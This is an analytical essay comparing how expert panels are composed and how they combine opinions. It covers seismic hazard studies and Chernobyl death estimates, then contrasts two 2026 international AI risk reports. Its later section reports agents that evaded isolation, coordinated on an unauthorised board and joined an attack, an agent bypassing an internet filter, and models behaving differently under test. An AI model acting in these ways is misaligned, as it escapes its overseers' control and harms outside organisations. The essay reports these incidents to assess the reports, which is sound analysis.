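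For example, suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance of damaging shaking at a plant, and their answers are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 500 in a million.

| How the organisers combine the answers | Chances per million per year |
|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 102.2 |
| Geometric mean of all five | 6.8 |
| Median of all five | 3 |
| Mean without the fifth expert | 2.75 |
| Mean after the fourth and fifth form a team | 14 |

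The fifth expert's estimate accounts for 98% of the mean, so doubling the other four estimates would barely change it. In the last row, the fourth and fifth experts agree on 50, which is ten times the fourth's estimate and a tenth of the fifth's. The mean of the four remaining answers (1, 2, 3 and 50) is 14, down from 102, although nobody has any new information about earthquakes. Asking teams instead of individuals can therefore change the result substantially without any bias towards a sponsor.

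There is a good argument for using the mean instead of the median. If each of the five experts has a one-in-five chance of being right, the chance of damaging shaking is 102 in a million, and a regulator who plans for the median of three in a million will be badly unprepared. Choosing an averaging rule can't show whether the high estimate comes from knowledge that the other experts lack or from a faulty model, so the organisers should investigate that directly.

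The extreme answers explain much of the gap between the two studies, but perhaps not all of it. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) found that the medians differed far less than the means, and *Imperfect science* (1997) describes the medians as generally in agreement. But the National Research Council looked at three widely separated sites and found that Livermore's median was well above EPRI's at two.

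Further work at Livermore traced the disagreement to how the organisers had obtained the experts' answers. Once the researchers allowed for this, the gap between the means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors.

### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

The regulator, the US Department of Energy and EPRI then jointly funded a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee to write better rules. It had seven members and was chaired by Robert Budnitz, who had also served on Lewis's review group. Budnitz and colleagues concluded that studies disagreed mainly because of their procedures and less because of technical differences. They also thought procedural mistakes could be harder for a reviewer to spot than technical ones.

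One common mistake was confusion about what an expert was there to do. The committee distinguished three roles:

- A proponent argues for a particular model or position.
- An evaluator weighs all the positions, including her own, and judges how well the evidence supports each.
- An integrator combines the positions into one result that represents both the range of reasonable interpretations and how credible each one is.

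The same person can take different roles at different times. An expert who has spent ten years developing a model may first explain it to the panel as a proponent. When she later acts as an evaluator, she has to give weight to well-supported rival models. If organisers average the experts' own models, as Livermore came close to doing, they treat proponents as if they were evaluators.

Budnitz and colleagues did not expect experts to agree on the answer to a complex question. They described four kinds of consensus. The experts might all accept the same model or the same probability distribution. They might agree only that a distribution fairly represents the range of opinions on the panel, or in the whole informed scientific community. Experts who disagree strongly about earthquakes can still reach the last two kinds. The "broad consensus" that the UN AI panel claims could mean any of the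 four.

The committee also recommended more elaborate procedures for more difficult questions.

| Level | Procedure |
|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reviews the literature and weighs the models |
| 2 | The integrator also consults proponents and other specialists |
| 3 | The integrator brings these people together to debate at workshops |
| 4 | A facilitator leads a panel of evaluators and combines their assessments |

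At Level 4, each expert first evaluates the range of positions, then advises the facilitator on how to represent the wider community's opinion. The facilitator should arrange the discussions so that equal weights are fair by the end. If one expert's answer would still distort the result, the facilitator can give it less weight. The sponsors supported this rule because always using equal weights could let one outlier determine the final hazard estimate.

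An integrator with this power could easily silence a minority that is right. Budnitz and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the integrator to explain the result in writing and inviting reviewers to watch the process from the start. They insisted that the integrator was not a "super-expert" with the final say on whose science was best. The Chair of the *International AI Safety Report* faces weaker safeguards. He also has to represent a range of opinions, but he does not publish the weights he gives them.

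The National Research Council thought the committee's most important message was that careful selection of experts and skilful facilitation improve a study. The Council's panel had complained earlier, in a 1995 letter, that the draft rules seemed to apply to more kinds of facility than the committee could justify (National Research Council). Few sponsors outside the nuclear industry could afford a Level 4 study.

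### What happened when people used the rules

The first large studies gave mixed results, and following the rules evidently did not guarantee that the people who had to pay for the consequences would accept the answer. Swiss nuclear operators paid for a Level 4 study, PEGASOS, which ended in 2004 and estimated much higher hazards than earlier work. Jens-Uwe Klügel, an engineer at one of the plants, argued in a journal that its method of combining experts' opinions was unsound and had exaggerated the danger. The operators then paid for a second project, which refined the estimates and lasted until 2013.

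At the request of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, government seismologists collected lessons from the more elaborate studies in USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009). The Commission issued its own practical guidance in 2012 and updated it in 2018 to cover all four levels. Complexity and cost increase from Level 1 to Level 4, according to the 2018 update. The Commission regards Levels 3 and 4 as offering similar assurance for nuclear plants, and Level 3 has become the more common choice. In a Level 3 study, a small team runs the evaluation, while outside specialists supply data and defend their models at workshops.

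The 1997 rules asked experts to estimate what the whole informed community would think, which is difficult to check and could favour popular opinions. The newer guidance requires them to represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. Whether a model counts now depends on whether its supporters can defend it with evidence, not on how popular it is.

The rules did help settle the original dispute. The regulator, the Department of Energy and EPRI jointly sponsored a Level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States, published in 2012. It replaced the rival descriptions of those sources from the 1980s, and plant owners in the region used it to re-examine their sites after the Fukushima accident. Former opponents were able to agree on a process and accept the result, but their agreement doesn't establish that the result is accurate,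 and the large earthquakes that would test it may not come for centuries.

### Governments' scientists on the UN radiation committee

International bodies that assess radiation have chosen their experts differently. The UN General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation in 1955, when governments were worried about fallout from bomb tests. It now has 31 member states, each of which appoints a scientist to represent it, usually with several advisers. A small secretariat and outside consultants prepare drafts, which the national delegations discuss and adopt.

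The members of the UN AI panel, by contrast, serve in a personal capacity. Radiation specialists who represent governments may find it harder to criticise their country's nuclear industry, and many come from national agencies with responsibilities for radiation. But governments can't easily disown estimates that their own scientists have accepted. The committee had both American and Soviet delegates, and it still issued major reports on radiation in 1958 and 1962, during the Cold War.

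The radiation committee is separate from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The agency sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and it publishes safety standards. Its founding statute also requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. The radiation committee does none of these things. Politicians who want an "IAEA for AI" are usually asking for inspections and rules, but the UN AI panel's job is more like the radiation committee's. An agency that both promotes a technology and reports on its dangers has a conflict of interest that a purely scientific committee can avoid.

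### How many people did Chernobyl kill?

The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine killed two workers almost at once, and 28 more people died of acute radiation sickness within months. The radiation committee also attributed to the accident a large share of the more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children. Fifteen of these patients had died by 2005. But estimates of total deaths, including those from future cancers, range from a few thousand to tens of thousands.

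In 1996, Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues made the main projections for the three worst-affected countries. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv), and the average person receives about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources.

| Group | People | Average dose | Projected cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, 1986–87 | 200,000 | 100 mSv | 2,200 |
| People evacuated from near the plant | 135,000 | 10 mSv | 160 |
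| Residents of the most contaminated areas | 270,000 | 50 mSv | 1,600 |
| Residents of other contaminated areas | 6,800,000 | 7 mSv | About 5,000 |

The first three groups add up to about 4,000 deaths. In September 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, used that figure in a press release. The first sentence said that up to 4,000 people could eventually die, and credited the conclusion to "more than 100 scientists". The release explained only further down that the figure covered just 600,000 or so people. The World Health Organization's full report in 2006 added the fourth group, which raised the total to about 9,000.

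Both totals came from the same research but differed because of a choice about whom to count. Having more than 100 scientists involved did not make that choice clear to readers.

Extending the projection to the rest of Europe raised the total again. In 2006 Cardis and colleagues estimated about 16,000 cancer deaths across the continent by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. That year Ian Fairlie and David Sumner projected 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide in a report for a Green member of the European Parliament. Greenpeace published an estimate of about 93,000, based on cancer statistics from Belarus.

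The choice of dose model matters as much as the choice of population. Most of these projections assume that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Fairlie and Sumner started from a collective dose (the number of people exposed multiplied by their average dose) of 600,000 person-sieverts. This gives 30,000 deaths if each person-sievert causes 0.05 deaths, and 60,000 if it causes 0.1. If doses below 100 mSv do no harm, almost all the projected deaths outside the most exposed groups disappear.

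Scientists can't settle this by counting cancers. In the fourth group in the table, more than 800,000 cancer deaths would be expected from other causes, so another 5,000 would raise the total by only about 0.6%. Small changes in smoking or diagnosis could easily hide an increase that small.

The radiation committee decided not to project deaths among people who received low doses, because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. This is scientifically defensible, but it has the same weakness as the climate panel's treatment of ice in 2007. Someone who sees only the number of confirmed deaths may conclude that there were no others. A more useful report would give total deaths for each population under each dose model, so that readers could see how the assumptions change the result.

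An AI panel faces similar choices when it estimates the harm from something like AI-assisted fraud. It could count victims in a few well-studied countries or worldwide, and it could include only confirmed cases or add those that a model predicts. If the panel publishes a single number, these choices may affect the result more than its members' knowledge of AI does.

### What AI lacks

Rasmussen's team had two advantages that AI panels lack. The first was failure data. Engineers can test a type of pump thousands of times and expect the next one to behave similarly. Nobody has a comparable failure rate for an AI system's safeguards, because the rate depends on who is trying to defeat them, the developer may change the system within months, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

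The second advantage was general agreement on how a serious accident could happen. A reactor could release a very large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melted, so the team could work backwards from that event. AI specialists do not agree on an equivalent event, or on the steps that would lead from a present-day system to an irreversible loss of control. Even for reactors, reviewers were unsure whether the study had given enough weight to fires and earthquakes, and possible AI accidents are much less well defined.

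Independence would also be hard to achieve. If a company uses one copy of a model to supervise another, the two may share a flaw, like two pumps from the same faulty batch. Multiplying their failure rates would then make the arrangement look far safer than it is.

Some researchers already divide AI risks into steps and ask experts to estimate each one, as in the ransomware model that required 50 estimates from each expert. This makes assumptions easier to inspect, but an error the experts share can compound across the steps. If a chain has six steps and the experts overestimate the probability of each by a factor of two, the final estimate will be 64 times too high.

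Lewis and colleagues sensibly advised that where data are poor, analysts can still use trees to map how accidents might unfold, but should state the limits of their knowledge and not feel pressed to quantify what they can't. An AI panel could follow this advice by publishing its proposed routes to a loss of control, citing the evidence for each step and noting which steps have none. It could also borrow the seismic committee's rules more easily than its calculations. For one disputed question, such as whether current training methods lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, the panel could invite proponents from both sides to a workshop, appoint evaluators who have not taken a public position, and publish the weight each evaluator gives to each explanation.

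## Do differently composed AI panels reach different conclusions?

Livermore and EPRI estimated the same danger at the same nuclear sites, so their disagreement was easy to see. The two international AI reports are harder to compare because their authors had different mandates and published five months apart. The table compares what Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 with what the United Nations panel wrote in July, and lists the length of each treatment and its main evidence.

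| Subject | *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | UN report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Eight pages. Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving. Mostly laboratory studies | One main paragraph, with no source. Current oversight is "unable to adequately manage" a growing risk |
| Biological misuse | Seven pages. Several developers could not exclude that their models would help novices make weapons. Partly companies' own tests | A short entry under evidence gaps. AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood. No study named |
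| Cyber misuse | Seven pages. Attackers already use AI, and it may help defenders as much. A competition and company analyses | A long box. AI has found software flaws up to 27 years old, which helps both sides. Mainly Anthropic and Mozilla |
| Jobs | Five pages. No overall effect so far, but some decline for young workers. Studies from several countries | Part of a section. Young American workers have lost ground, while Danish data show almost no effect. Largely the same research |
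| Information integrity | Seven pages. Manipulation is "documented but not yet widespread". Mostly experiments | Two sections. Disinformation "is undermining a trustworthy information ecosystem". Experiments and election cases |
| Children | No section | Parts of two sections. AI-generated abuse material is "increasing exponentially". UNICEF and the Internet Watch Foundation |
| Environment | Left out deliberately | A few paragraphs. Harm is growing, but nobody measures it in a standard way. Energy, water and waste studies |
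| Unequal access | Short passages. Adoption is above 50% in two countries and below 10% in many poorer ones. Microsoft data | Two sections. Most countries depend on systems they cannot inspect. UN agencies and academic studies |
| Benefits | Short passages on science and productivity | A full section. Gains are real but depend on local conditions. Trials and case studies |

### Differences that mandate and date explain

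In his foreword to the February report, Bengio explains that he and his colleagues narrowed its scope partly to complement the UN panel. The difference in coverage was therefore planned, and the report's omission of children and the environment doesn't mean that its writers thought those risks small. The UN panel also promised a "balanced" analysis of risks and opportunities, which accounts for most of its extra pages on benefits.

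The February report and the United Nations panel differ on cyberattacks mainly because of when they were written. Four months after the February report's cut-off date in December 2025, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The United Nations panel had time to include this. It also reported that the best score on CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known software flaws, had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. The February writers would probably have used stronger language if they had seen these results.

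The two groups also measure the pace of progress over different periods. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled every seven months since 2019, whereas a chart in the United Nations report shows a doubling time of 4.6 months since October 2024. An agent that can manage two-hour tasks would reach eight-hour tasks in 14 months at the first rate and in about nine at the second. Both figures come from the research organisation METR, so the choice of starting date explains the difference.

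### Differences that may come from the members

A subject may appear in only one report because the panels had different mandates, and one report may have newer numbers because it was published later. Mandate and date don't easily explain why two panels describe similar evidence on the same subject differently, so those differences in wording are where to look for an effect of membership.

The findings on jobs offer little evidence that panel composition affected the conclusions. Both panels found declines among young workers in exposed occupations and hardly any change in total employment. The United Nations summary oddly claims that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new", while the body of the report says that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that were new compared with 1940. Haste is a more likely explanation for this discrepancy than the panelists' backgrounds.

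Information integrity is a stronger candidate for a difference between the panels. Both cite experiments in which AI changed people's opinions, but the United Nations panel also calls the erosion of shared reality one of the "foundational threats to democratic society". Its own figures seem to fit the milder February wording better. Between July 2023 and July 2024, researchers identified 82 deepfakes of public figures across 38 countries, or about two per country. The researchers may have missed some, and one well-timed fake could do great damage, but the count is weak evidence that the problem is widespread.

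The panel is also inconsistent about elections. It first cites documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced" by deepfakes, but says in a later box that experts dispute whether AI interfered in some of these cases. Having a journalist as co-chair and several digital rights specialists as members may have made the panel readier to accept the stronger claim, though separate working groups could also have written the two passages without comparing them.

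The two reports present similar facts about safeguards but differ in emphasis. Bengio and colleagues write that technical safeguards "are improving but still show significant limitations". According to the web page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the central warning of the panel's report is that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. Both may be right, since safeguards can improve and still fall behind, but a minister would find the second statement more urgent.

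The UN report is gloomier than the February report on some topics, but it is more positive about AI's effect on programming. The UN panel cites studies that found gains in coding. It omits an experiment, included in the February report, in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it had made them faster.

### The members' own research

The United Nations panel's membership shows most clearly in its report's references. At least eight members besides Bengio wrote or co-wrote work that the report cites. That is natural for a panel of specialists, but it means that different members would have brought different sources.

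- The estimate that over 1,000 languages are ready for inclusion in AI systems comes from a preprint co-written by Anna Korhonen, a member.
- The diagram that explains why fluent text may be false comes from an article co-written by Bernhard Schölkopf, another member.
- The statement that concentrated computing power creates "a risk for authoritarianism" cites *Technofascism*, by the member Mark Coeckelbergh, and *Technofeudalism*, by the economist Yanis Varoufakis.

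The third example matters most because the claim is political and many economists would dispute those two works. A panel without Coeckelbergh might have made the same point, but it would probably have needed other support.

A panel's examples also reflect its members' nationalities. The UN panel, which has a Russian member, mentions the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT. The February report's table of 12 language models includes American, Chinese, Korean and European models but no Russian ones. The UN panel also cites a health assistant with 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for a foreign rival. It doesn't name the product, but its source is a trade-magazine article about an assistant from the Russian company SberHealth. Wider membership brought in an example that the other group missed, though a strict reviewer might have rejected the evidence for it.

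In a comparable case, the February report by Bengio and colleagues describes research on "non-agentic AI systems that are trustworthy by design", which could help supervise less reliable agents. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, works on this approach. The report covers it in two sentences among many other methods, so LawZero's work gets no special prominence. But "trustworthy by design" is a generous description of an approach that nobody has yet shown to work at scale, and the UN report does not mention it.

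### Why the reports are not independent confirmations

The two reports share a chair and several other contributors, and the United Nations panel's report also contains eight citations to the series that Bengio chairs. Eight is few for a report with 386 references, two of which are separate entries for the same February report. But two of the eight citations support the "main takeaway" of a section, one on security and the other on governance. Tracing three of the citations to their origins gives quite different results.

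The UN panel cites the February report for the idea of an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues introduce it as "what this Report calls the 'evidence dilemma'", so the term comes from the report series itself. The two reports therefore present the same argument, and no separate study confirms it.

**Biological misuse.** The United Nations panel writes that "studies show" AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but it cites none. Its only citation on biological threats from private actors is to an interim update of Bengio's series. In the 2026 edition of that series, Bengio and colleagues rely partly on the fact that developers added safeguards in 2025 after testing their own models. Anthropic, for example, added them to Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out that the model would help novices. The UN panel's warning is therefore based partly, at two steps removed,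 on tests that companies ran on their own products. Those tests failed to rule out a danger, which is weaker evidence than demonstrating one.

The UN panel attributes recent progress partly to letting models compute for longer before they answer. The February report illustrates this with an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which a model scored higher on mathematics and science questions when it had more time. The experiment is published, so outsiders can check and repeat it.

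Many of the panel's other sources were also written by people who worked on the February report. The panel cites Daron Acemoglu, a Senior Adviser to that report, for its lowest estimate of economic gains. Its main figures on persuasion come from a study whose authors include Helen Margetts, another Senior Adviser, and Kobi Hackenburg, an informal reviewer. For AI agents, it repeatedly cites a paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the report's writers. These researchers are well known and it would be strange to avoid their work, but a mistake by one of them could easily appear in both reports.

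The formula for the effective number of experts also applies to reports. If the errors in two reports have a correlation of 0.5, the pair is equivalent to about 1.33 independent reports. Nobody has measured the actual correlation, and it surely varies by subject. It is probably high for the evidence dilemma and lower for languages, where the two groups used different studies.

### Assessments by other groups

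*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore. The organisers invited more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from rival American and Chinese institutions. The Consensus shows that researchers from competing countries can accept a common research agenda. It adds little independent evidence about the size of any risk, because the participants used the first safety report as a starting point and the organisers included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. Russell and Zhang later became Senior Advisers to the 2026 safety report.

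*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on biological dangers and benefits, is a better comparison. The academies' staff collect nominations for the committee that writes such a report, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences appoints the members, without a government vote or recruitment by a chair. Candidates must disclose possible conflicts of interest, and the public can comment on the provisional list.

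The academies' committee found that existing biological AI tools could help to design simple structures such as toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. It added that someone would still have to make any such design in a laboratory. These findings sound more reassuring than either international report, mostly because the committee concentrated on specialised design tools, whereas the companies had tested whether a chatbot could guide a novice through known procedures. A government could accept both findings and worry only about chatbots helping novices.

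Even a specialist committee's finding can become outdated quickly. In September 2025, six months after the academies published, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported 16 working viruses whose complete genomes an AI model had written. The result does not flatly contradict the committee, because these viruses infect bacteria and the researchers used a known virus as a guide, but the committee's finding now depends much more on the words "from scratch".

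### Checking the reports against later events

The United Nations panel reported that the best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI, which made the test, declared that tier saturated. The panel's figure was a fair summary in the spring, but by autumn it understated AI's ability.

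The 88% should also be read with caution because the UN panel does not state which version of the test it comes from. In June, Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

The forecasts in the February report were less accurate. Bengio and colleagues quote experts who gave AI a 50% chance of reaching a score of 55% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and a score of 75% by 2030. If the UN panel's 88% score is for comparable problems, AI passed the score forecast for 2030 about four years early.

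Bengio and colleagues also wrote that the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks lasting "just over two hours". Because the report had a December cut-off, this figure was out of date by the time it was published. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already given 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, on a revised set of tasks. METR later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to a fifth, but even the reduced figure would be about twice the report's.

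The United Nations panel's claim about AI-written code was carelessly sourced but roughly right. The panel wrote that "AI developers" use AI to generate 75% of their new code, citing only a blog post by Google's chief executive. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic later claimed that AI wrote more than 80% of its own code in May. Two companies' claims about themselves are still weak evidence for a claim about the whole industry.

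The most serious point of comparison is AI agents that break instructions. Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had seen early forms of this behaviour in laboratories, but that models "typically fail in basic ways or are detected". The United Nations panel warned that nobody could guarantee obedience, and wrote that evidence of violations was accumulating and that new risks "may arise from interactions between multiple agents".

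Ten days after the UN panel published, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

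On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic had misconfigured those tests, so the models may have attacked real targets without disobeying anyone. The evidence of disobedience from OpenAI in September is clearer. An agent in training bypassed a filter meant to restrict its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

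| Statement | Verdict by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| February: agents that misbehave usually fail or get caught | Too weak. Hundreds of agents succeeded, and OpenAI took a week to connect them to the attack |
| February: current systems cannot cause a loss of control | Still defensible under the report's strict definition, because people regained control |
| July: nobody can guarantee that agents will obey, and violations are accumulating | About right |
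| July: agents have broken safety instructions "in laboratory settings" | Too weak. The summer's incidents began in tests but reached real organisations |
| July: interactions between agents may create new risks | Right about the danger, but too tentative |
| July: agents will soon do work that takes programmers days or weeks | Open. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable |

None of these statements proved too strong. That supports Ressa's description of the UN report as a floor, but only for AI agents and only over three months. Both reports also erred in the same direction, and neither group's mix of members prevented this. One would expect such errors when two groups read the same evidence about a technology that then advances faster than the evidence.

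### An experiment with two panels

The two reports differ in membership, mandate, cut-off date, time available, review and the rule for settling disputes. One pair of reports is too few to work out how much each factor affected their conclusions. The shared chair and sources may also hide differences that two fully separate groups would have shown.

Organisers could isolate the effect of membership by drawing two panels at random from a single pool. The organisers of NeurIPS, an AI conference, did something similar in 2014 when they split their reviewing committee at random and had both halves judge the same 166 papers. The halves disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. If each half had accepted papers at random at the conference's usual rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. The decisions therefore depended heavily on which half of the committee reviewed a paper.

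For AI risk, the organisers could recruit 40 qualified people and randomly divide them into two panels of 20, balanced by discipline, region and employer. Both panels would receive the same evidence, questions and written procedure, and would have eight weeks to finish. They would have separate support staff and no contact with each other.

Before discussion, every member would privately rate about 50 statements from 0 to 100, such as "current training methods lead agents to adopt their own goals". They would rate them again at the end, and each panel would write a ten-page summary. Each official would then read one panel's summary, without knowing about the other panel, and record how serious they thought each risk was. The first ratings would show how much the panels differed because of who was on them, and the second would show whether discussion had widened or narrowed the gap. The officials'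 answers would show whether the differences between the panels affected how seriously readers took the risks.

Chance alone would produce some disagreement. If members' ratings of a statement typically vary by 25 points, the averages of two random panels of 20 will typically differ by about eight points (25 × √(2/20) = 7.9). A gap of less than about 16 points on one statement would therefore be unremarkable.

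Comparing two similar panels can show only how much their conclusions depend on chance in who is selected. To find out what happens when a chair or a government favours one kind of expert, the organisers would need panels with deliberately different mixes. Suppose safety researchers rate a risk 30 points higher than everyone else. Raising their share of a panel from a quarter to three-quarters should then raise its average by 15 points. With one pair of panels, the margin for chance would be 16 points, so the organisers could barely distinguish this effect from chance. Four pairs would reduce the margin to about eight points, and the effect should be visible.

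Four pairs would require 160 experts, and it would be hard to find that many with no ties to the existing reports. The participants would also know that no government was waiting for their answer, so they might compromise less than members of a real panel.

The UN panel could run a smaller version of this comparison with its existing members. For its planned thematic brief on child safety, it could divide its 40 members by lot, have each half draft the findings separately, and publish both drafts with the final text. Bengio and Ressa would have to join different halves or stay out of both. Because the members already know one another's opinions, the halves would be more alike than two new panels, so a large difference between their drafts would be more informative.
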